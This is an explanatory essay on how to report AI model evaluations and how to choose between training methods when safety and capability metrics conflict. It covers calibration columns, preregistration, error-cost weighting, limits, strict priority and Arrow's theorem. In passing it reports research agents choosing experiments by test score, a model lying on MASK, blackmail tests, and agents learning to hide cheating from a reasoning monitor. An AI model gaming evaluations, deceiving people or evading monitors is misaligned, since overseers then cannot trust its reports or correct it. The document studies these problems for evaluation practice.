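No run used only the colour metric. Of the 25 runs that used only the shape metric, 13 used it when it was the more flattering of the two and 12 when it was the less flattering, so there is no sign that the agents chose metrics to look good. The order of the instructions heavily influenced Agent Laboratory's choice. The AI Scientist v2 used neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs, and substituted others such as F1 or the training loss.

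Agent Laboratory chose its metrics while planning, before it had any results, so it could not pick the better-looking one. The result may reflect the timing of the choice more than how the agent would behave if it could see both scores. A second metric can also go unreported without any intent to hide it. In half of its runs, Agent Laboratory ignored one of the two metrics because the other came first.

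The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both favoured experiments with high test scores. Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection step five finished projects, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, and then reversed only their scores on the final test data. The AI Scientist v2 never selected the worst-ranked project before the reversal, but did so 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score inflates published accuracy, so the first metric can be misleading even when the second is reported.

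The experiment also shows that an auditor can learn little from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of faulty practice, and in half of the cases the paper didn't have the fault. For misuse of metrics, the model was right 49% of the time from the paper alone, no better than chance, and 73.5% of the time when it also had the agent's logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 29% of the papers without a metric problem. The researchers had added some of the faults deliberately, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones.

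An agent's logs can show results that it measured but didn't publish, and human researchers rarely leave such a complete record. These agents date from 2025, though, and older language models such as o3-mini wrote some of the code, so newer agents may behave differently.

### A calibration column

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, and that leaderboards add a column for it. Reviewers would treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like missing training settings. More researchers would then measure calibration, and readers would see the result beside accuracy.

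A calibration column would have shown the large difference between RLVR and RLCR on HotpotQA, where their accuracy was almost equal. It would need to state where the confidence values come from. It would also need to include a Brier score or AUROC, because a model whose confidence never varies can still get a good ECE.

Most benchmarks supply a judgement of whether each answer is right, but the confidence has to come from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are therefore only partly right to argue that most benchmarks already supply what the calculation needs. Asking the model for its confidence can lower accuracy, as it did for the GRPO model described in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Researchers can avoid this by asking after the model has answered, as Damani and colleagues did with their RLVR model. Essays and other open-ended responses have no agreed definition of confidence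 or correctness, so the column would be hard to fill in for them.

### Tu and colleagues' minimum standard

Tu and colleagues propose a broader standard for papers on RLVR, which they think could also apply to supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. It has three parts:

1. Compare models with the same number of attempts per question, plot accuracy against that number, and report variation over at least three random seeds.
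2. Beside every accuracy figure, give the share of questions not attempted, the accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and a calibration metric. If a language model grades the answers, repeat the grading with different prompts.
3. Check whether the model has memorised the benchmark, and include at least one test set that shows no sign of this.

Even the capability metric that is reported is often unreliable. Tu and colleagues re-tested seven RLVR models under uniform conditions. Of the 14 published scores they compared with their own, eight were higher and six were lower. The largest difference was for Open-RS3-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, where the published score was 46.7% and the re-test score was 30.9%. Some of the published scores used different sampling settings or averaged over more attempts, so the differences don't show that anyone misreported results.

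The second part of the standard would have revealed the fall in abstentions that Tu and colleagues measured on factual questions. It would probably have missed the hallucination tax, because a model that tries every ordinary maths problem both before and after training shows no change in abstention. The tax appeared only when Song, Shi and Zhao tested models on unanswerable questions, which the standard doesn't require.

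The standard Tu and colleagues propose also has no test of jailbreak resistance or faithful reasoning. They write elsewhere in the paper that it requires attention to instruction following, either in the reward or in a separate test, but their three-part list omits this. They also don't specify where the confidence scores should come from, so two papers could both meet the standard and report calibration figures that aren't comparable.

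### Naming metrics in advance

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for student researchers, recommends choosing one primary metric before the experiment, along with a small set of secondary ones, and reporting them all, whether or not the results favor the method. McGreivy and Hakim go further and recommend registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before the researchers run the experiment, and the journal or conference promises to publish the results if the researchers follow the plan. Researchers would then have less to gain from hiding a bad result.

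Thomas registered predictions for 40 new test conditions, with a target of 90% correct, and reported that only 27 (67.5%) were right. Without that target, a reader might have taken the result for a success.

Registering metrics in advance makes it harder to drop one, but doesn't require anyone to include a safety-relevant one. Researchers who register only accuracy can follow their plan exactly and never measure calibration. It is also harder than in medicine to verify that a plan came before the experiment, because a researcher can fine-tune a small model privately in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. Registration would work better with a required list of metrics and with logs of when each run took place.

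None of this binds a laboratory, which can release a model without submitting a paper. A published risk framework can help if it names a test and a limit, as xAI's did for lying on MASK, because outsiders can then check whether the next model card includes the result. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard reporting templates, disclosure requirements, and "safe harbours" that protect developers who report in good faith. A safe harbour could reduce the legal risk of publishing a bad figure, but the developer would still look worse than a competitor that published nothing.

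## How to choose between methods when the metrics disagree

Five rules can help in choosing a training method when a paper or model card reports safety-relevant and capability metrics that disagree. It makes sense to try them in the order below, because only the last three require a judgement about how much each metric matters.

### Discard dominated methods

A developer lists the metrics that matter before seeing any results, measures every method on all of them, and drops any method if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one.

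Discarding every method that another method beats on all metrics narrows the choice most when there are few metrics. If two metrics are unrelated, one of two methods will beat the other on both half the time. With five unrelated metrics the chance falls to 1 in 16, and with ten to about 1 in 500. Real metrics overlap, so this happens more often in practice, but with many metrics most methods will still remain.

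Noise can also make it unclear whether one method dominates another. RLCR is far better calibrated than RLVR, but its accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower, so it doesn't strictly dominate RLVR. Treating a gap this small as a tie is reasonable if the test was large enough to detect a loss that would matter. Here the true loss could still be two or three points, which would matter to some developers.

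A dominated method may also have an advantage that the metrics don't measure, such as being cheaper to train or run. The developer can add cost as a metric, but then fewer methods will be dominated.

### Look for a method that removes the conflict

If no method dominates, the next step is to find out why the metrics conflict and address the cause, starting with the easiest changes. Changing the prompt requires no training and was enough to remove the disagreement between the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. If the reward causes the conflict, a new reward may help, as RLCR's did for calibration.

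Searching for a method that does well on both metrics works best when the conflict comes from the training procedure. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no method can be both highly accurate and robust on an artificial task they constructed, so a search there would never succeed. Developers working with real data rarely have such a proof, so they can't tell whether to keep searching. They can at least decide in advance how much time and computing to spend.

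A developer who tries thirty variants will probably find one that leads on both metrics partly by luck. That variant may also be worse on a third property. In Janiak and colleagues' comparison, DPO did well on both factuality and avoiding harmful answers, but its answers were much less concise than PPO's.

### Weight the metrics by the cost of errors

If the conflict remains, the developer can put a price on errors. Let k be the number of right answers that would make up for one wrong answer, and let an abstention count as zero. With the SimpleQA percentages that OpenAI published, the scores are:

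$$\text{o4-mini: } 24 - 75k \qquad\qquad \text{gpt-5-thinking-mini: } 22 - 26k$$

The two models score equally when 49k = 2, or k is about 0.04. The more accurate model, o4-mini, therefore scores higher only if a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. With the figures from Kalai and colleagues' rerun, the break-even value of k is 0.08, which is still very low.

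The scores can also show that neither model is worth using. A model with a negative score does worse than a program that always replies "I don't know". o4-mini's score is negative when k is above 0.32, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is negative when k is above 0.85.

A developer who can't put an exact figure on k can still use the break-even value, because they only need to know whether k is above or below it. The table below gives the break-even values for four pairs of models, with both models in each pair tested on the same questions. The o3 row assumes that OpenAI's PersonQA figures are shares of all questions.

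| More accurate model | More cautious model | Extra right answers per 100 | Extra wrong answers per 100 | Break-even k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 2 | 49 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 24.7 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9 | 17 | 0.53 |
| o3 | o1 | 12 | 17 | 0.71 |

If a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good, the cautious model is the better choice in all four rows.

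The price can also go into the test itself. OpenAI's 2025 paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and grading it like the exams that Tan and colleagues considered, with 1 point for a right answer and t/(1 − t) off for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability p of being right,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p > t$$

so answering pays only above the stated confidence. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

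By the same formula, a penalty of k for each wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of k/(1 + k). For the SimpleQA pair, the break-even threshold is 4%, so o4-mini suits only someone who would want an answer with a 4% chance of being right. This matches the raw counts, since o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per 100 than the other model and got 2 more right, and 2/51 is about 4%.

National exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, but AI benchmarks rarely do. Of ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed, nine graded answers as either right or wrong, and only one could give any credit for "I don't know".

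Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would equal the harm it causes, but OpenAI considers that impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Stating the confidence threshold in the prompt partly avoids this problem. When the threshold is unstated, a cautious model does best under one penalty and a bold model under another, but a model that is told the threshold could do best at every one by adjusting how often it abstains. The developer would then no longer have to choose between caution and boldness, since each user could set the threshold. Testers can check whether a model adjusts by comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds. OpenAI leaves open whether current models pass this test.

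A single penalty still treats all errors alike, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Getting a drug dose wrong is much more serious than getting the year of an engineering award wrong, so a developer may need different penalties for different kinds of question.

Weighting is harder when the two metrics come from different prompts, because the result then depends on how common each kind of prompt is. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training on SafeChain left a model with 56.3% reasoning accuracy and 30.8% harmful answers, while DirectRefusal left it with 32.5% and 0.8%. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and the rest resembled the reasoning tests, DirectRefusal would give about 238 fewer right answers and 0.3 fewer harmful ones per 1,000 requests than SafeChain. It would be the better choice only if preventing one harmful answer mattered more than getting about 800 right answers. If 1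 request in 10 were harmful, the threshold would be about 7 right answers.

### Set a minimum on one metric and maximise the other

Some people who can't say how much extra capability would justify one more harmful answer can still say how many harmful answers are too many. They can set a limit, drop the methods that break it, and choose the most capable of the rest. This suits cases where a contract or law fixes the limit, or where harm rises sharply beyond some level.

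A training method can include a limit on errors that people would fail to notice. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes DAPO-V, which aims to do this for models that answer questions about images. If a model describes a cloudy sky as clear, anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake, but if it describes a boat as wooden, the picture may not show whether that is true.

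To measure the difference, 65 volunteers judged whether claims matched images, with five people per claim and 20 seconds for each judgement. Pang and colleagues called a false claim obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly. They called it elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. The risk for a model is then

$$L_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-a_i)\times\Pr(\text{model is wrong on question } i)$$

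where N is the number of questions with volunteer data and aᵢ is the share of volunteers who judged question i correctly. A model error counts 0.2 if four of five people got the question right, and 0.8 if only one did.

DAPO-V maximises accuracy while trying to keep this risk within a budget. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one receives a penalty proportional to λ(1 − aᵢ). After each update, λ rises if recent risk was above the budget and falls if it was below. λ works much like the penalty k, except that the developer chooses the acceptable risk and training adjusts λ.

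Pang and colleagues compared this method with DAPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it extends, which rewards only accuracy. They also compared it with versions that keep λ fixed. For the fixed versions, the table shows whichever of two λ values gave the higher overall accuracy.

| Model | Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, elusive questions | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy only | 70.0% | 44.5% | 0.169 |
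| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Fixed λ | 73.6% | 50.7% | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO-V | 72.8% | 54.2% | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy only | 77.8% | 58.9% | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed λ | 78.8% | 60.7% | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO-V | 78.3% | 64.7% | 0.112 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Accuracy only | 77.3% | 56.8% | 0.146 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Fixed λ | 78.5% | 63.8% | 0.123 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | DAPO-V | 79.0% | 65.1% | 0.118 |

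The dominance rule eliminates accuracy-only training, because DAPO-V beats it in every column on all three models. The choice between DAPO-V and a fixed λ is closer, because on the two Qwen models the fixed λ is more accurate overall but DAPO-V has lower risk. Those accuracy gaps could easily be chance, since they are under one point and the test questions are only part of a dataset of 2,728.

On validation data, a risk budget of 0.1 led to lower risk and higher accuracy on elusive questions than the strictest budget, zero, under which λ can never fall. On the final test, every model's risk was still above 0.1. Training with a budget therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within it, and a developer who needs the limit to hold has to check it on new data.

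Another problem with limits is that a method just inside the limit passes and one just outside fails, even if the difference is noise. Grok 4.1 lied on 49% of 1,000 MASK questions, and xAI's limit was 50%. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the model's true rate could well have been over the limit. To be 95% confident of meeting it, xAI would have needed a score of about 47% or lower. A limit also gives developers no incentive to do better than it requires.

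Laboratories' safety frameworks mostly put thresholds on dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a highly destructive cyberattack, or do AI research autonomously. A higher score on these tests is a reason for more protection and doesn't count in favor of the training method that produced it. The definitions use phrases such as "significant capability uplift", so someone has to turn them into a test with a cut-off before using them to rule out a model.

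### Give one metric strict priority

Under strict priority, a developer compares methods on the most important metric and uses the others only to break ties. Microsoft has proposed something similar for its MAI models. In November 2025, the company said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). On 14 September 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for six weeks of public consultation. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the draft as putting predictable safety and control above all-purpose superintelligence or unchecked autonomy.

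*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the order of priority: the code, then the policies of the businesses that build on the models, then users' preferences. Under the code, models must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide their actions from human auditors. If a model could complete a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

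These rules concern a model's behaviour, but they also imply a ranking of training methods. A method that completed more tasks by breaking the code more often would rank below one that completed fewer. Nobody yet knows how much this ranking would reduce capability, because Microsoft was not training on the draft when it published it. The company plans a revised version in late 2026 to guide models from 2027.

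The case for strict priority is strongest for properties that let people fix a model's other faults. If operators can't correct a model or shut it down, they can't repair those faults, and extra accuracy does little to make up for that.

In other cases, giving one metric strict priority can lead to extreme choices. The second metric matters only when methods tie on the first, and exact ties almost never happen, so a 0.1-point gain on the first metric outweighs a 20-point loss on the second. If avoiding harmful answers had strict priority, a developer would pick DirectRefusal over SafeChain no matter how rare harmful requests were. Tests also can't establish that a model never does something. If a model resists shutdown in none of 1,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

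An obvious fix is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the choices go round in a circle. Take three invented methods and treat safety scores within one point of each other as equal:

| Method | Safety score | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 98.0 | 60 |
| Y | 97.2 | 70 |
| Z | 96.4 | 80 |

Y beats X because they tie on safety and Y is more capable. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because it scores 1.6 points better on safety.

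A developer can break the circle by choosing the most capable method within one point of the best safety score, which gives Y. This rule sets a minimum safety score that depends on which methods are compared. Without X, Y would have the best safety score, Z would be within one point of it, and Z would win. Adding X changes the winner from Z to Y, even though X loses.

### Combining rankings and Arrow's theorem

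Some developers might hope to avoid both prices and limits by ranking the methods on each metric and averaging the ranks. Suppose A is more accurate than B, and B is better at refusing harmful requests. Their average ranks are equal until someone adds a third method, C:

| Methods compared | Order on accuracy | Order on refusals | A's average rank | B's average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
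| A and B | A, B | B, A | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With one version of C | A, C, B | B, A, C | 1.5 | 2 |
| With another version of C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 2 | 1.5 |

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on C, although neither A nor B has changed. Another method dominates C in both cases, so discarding dominated methods first would have prevented this. But that doesn't help if the order from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on calibration, and C, A, B on robustness, because no method dominates another. Counting metrics then produces another cycle, since A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

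The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. His theorem is about voting, but metrics can take the place of voters and methods the place of candidates. With at least three methods and two metrics, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives an overall order without circles, whatever the rankings on the individual metrics.
- If A ranks above B on every metric, A ranks above B overall.
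- The overall order of A and B depends only on how those two compare on each metric.
- No single metric determines the overall order whenever it separates two methods.

Averaging ranks violates the third condition, and counting metrics violates the first. Strict priority without a margin meets the first three conditions and violates the fourth by design.

The theorem doesn't apply to scores with units, because they measure how far apart methods are as well as their order. The score "right minus k times wrong" depends only on a method's own results, so adding a rival can't change how A compares with B. It also can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because every method gets one number.

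Weighing the metrics against each other requires an exchange rate between them, which someone has to choose and defend. This is fairly natural for right and wrong answers, because both are counts of answers to the same questions. But a calibration error of 0.03 or a monitorability score of 0.6 has no obvious equivalent in right answers, so a developer would first have to estimate something like how many extra errors users would catch.

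Rescaling every metric from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best makes the result depend on the candidates again. Suppose A gets 80 answers right and 15 wrong, while B gets 74 right and 8 wrong. Each is best on one metric and worst on the other, so they tie at 1 point each. Now add a third method that is worse than B on both metrics, with 50 right and 12 wrong. B's accuracy becomes 0.8 on the new scale, because 74 is 80% of the way from 50 to 80, and B wins by 1.8 to 1.

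### Who bears the cost of errors

The right value of k depends on whose losses it includes. A false answer harms the person who relies on it, while the developer may gain a higher place on an accuracy leaderboard. A laboratory that counted only its own losses from errors would therefore tend to set k too low. When a model complies with a harmful request, the user may get exactly what they wanted while someone else is harmed.

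User ratings can't settle how to weigh safety against capability. They helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and people harmed by someone else's use of a model never get to rate it.

Caution also has drawbacks, and other people may bear them. When Grok 4.6 refused more sensitive biology questions, legitimate researchers lost some help, while any reduction in the risk of an attack benefited everyone. Under Microsoft's draft code, a business's customers would sometimes find a model had stopped before finishing a task. Hennis advises warning whoever runs the service desk about this before users find out.

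This is a reason to use different rules for different harms. If errors hurt only the user, the user can sensibly set the confidence threshold. But users shouldn't be able to choose how readily the model helps with attacks on other people, so a fixed limit suits that case better.

### Researchers and laboratories

Researchers often don't have to choose. Readers will differ in how much weight they give to errors, so it is more useful to publish both metrics, along with the weight at which the methods tie, than to name one winner. Many methods also have a setting that trades one metric for the other, such as the share of unanswerable problems in Shi and colleagues' training data. For these methods, a curve of results at several settings is fairer than a single point.

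A laboratory has to choose which model to release, although it can release different models for different uses or, as OpenAI's revised launch rules allow, hold one back because testers have doubts. It also adds other safeguards, such as a filter on incoming requests, which may make up for weaker refusals. The laboratory should therefore compare complete systems as well as bare models. A researcher who wants to know how training changed the model should test it without the filter.

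Laboratories also choose between methods repeatedly. If each of ten updates loses one point on a safety test, each loss may look like noise, but the total is ten points. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the decline. For example, Grok's cooperation with misuse that the system prompt encouraged rose only slightly from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 but had doubled by Grok 4.20.

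### Keep one metric out of the selection

Whichever rule a developer uses, the winner's score will probably make it look better than it is. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally safe, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of four points, as in Fraser and colleagues' most variable case. On average, the checkpoint with the best score will look about 7.5 points safer than it is.

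Testing the winning method on new prompts of the same kind corrects for any luck in its original score, but it doesn't show whether the training improved results only on that kind of test. When Anthropic trained Claude on scenarios like its blackmail test, for example, Claude improved on that test but not in broader audits. Detecting this requires a different test of the same property that wasn't used for training or selection.

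Pang and colleagues ran a check of this kind, asking ten people to judge 100 false image descriptions from each version of LLaVA-OneVision without knowing which version had written them. People caught 70% of the untrained model's errors. They caught a larger share of DAPO-V's errors, and caught them faster. The study was small and covered only one of the three models, but it tested directly whether people notice the errors. The training instead used volunteers' judgements of other claims as a stand-in.

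If the reserved test contradicts the first one, the developer may be tempted to try the other candidates until one passes both. Doing so makes the reserved test part of the selection, so the developer would need a third test to check the result.

### When to favour capability

Some safety metrics measure their target too poorly to justify giving up much capability. If only a fifth of the variation between methods in a safety score reflects the property it should measure, then under simple assumptions the expected real gain from a ten-point lead is two points. A developer who gave up six points of well-measured accuracy for that gain might be making a poor trade, especially since accuracy also prevents errors.

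Optimising a weak metric can also do harm. Pang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their cheating from it. The monitor's results would have improved while the cheating became harder to catch. In such a case, leaving the metric out of training keeps it useful as a check.

This argument favours the more capable model only where extra capability is fairly harmless, as in school maths. If a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is poor, that doesn't show the model is safe, and the possible damage is large enough that even weak evidence of danger should count. In that case, it may be wiser to wait for a better test than to choose the more capable model.

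The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to release the more capable model. Google used a version of it to explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's worse results on automated safety tests, and outsiders couldn't check the explanation. Developers can make the argument more credible by measuring the grader's error rate on both models and deciding before the comparison what error rate would disqualify the test.
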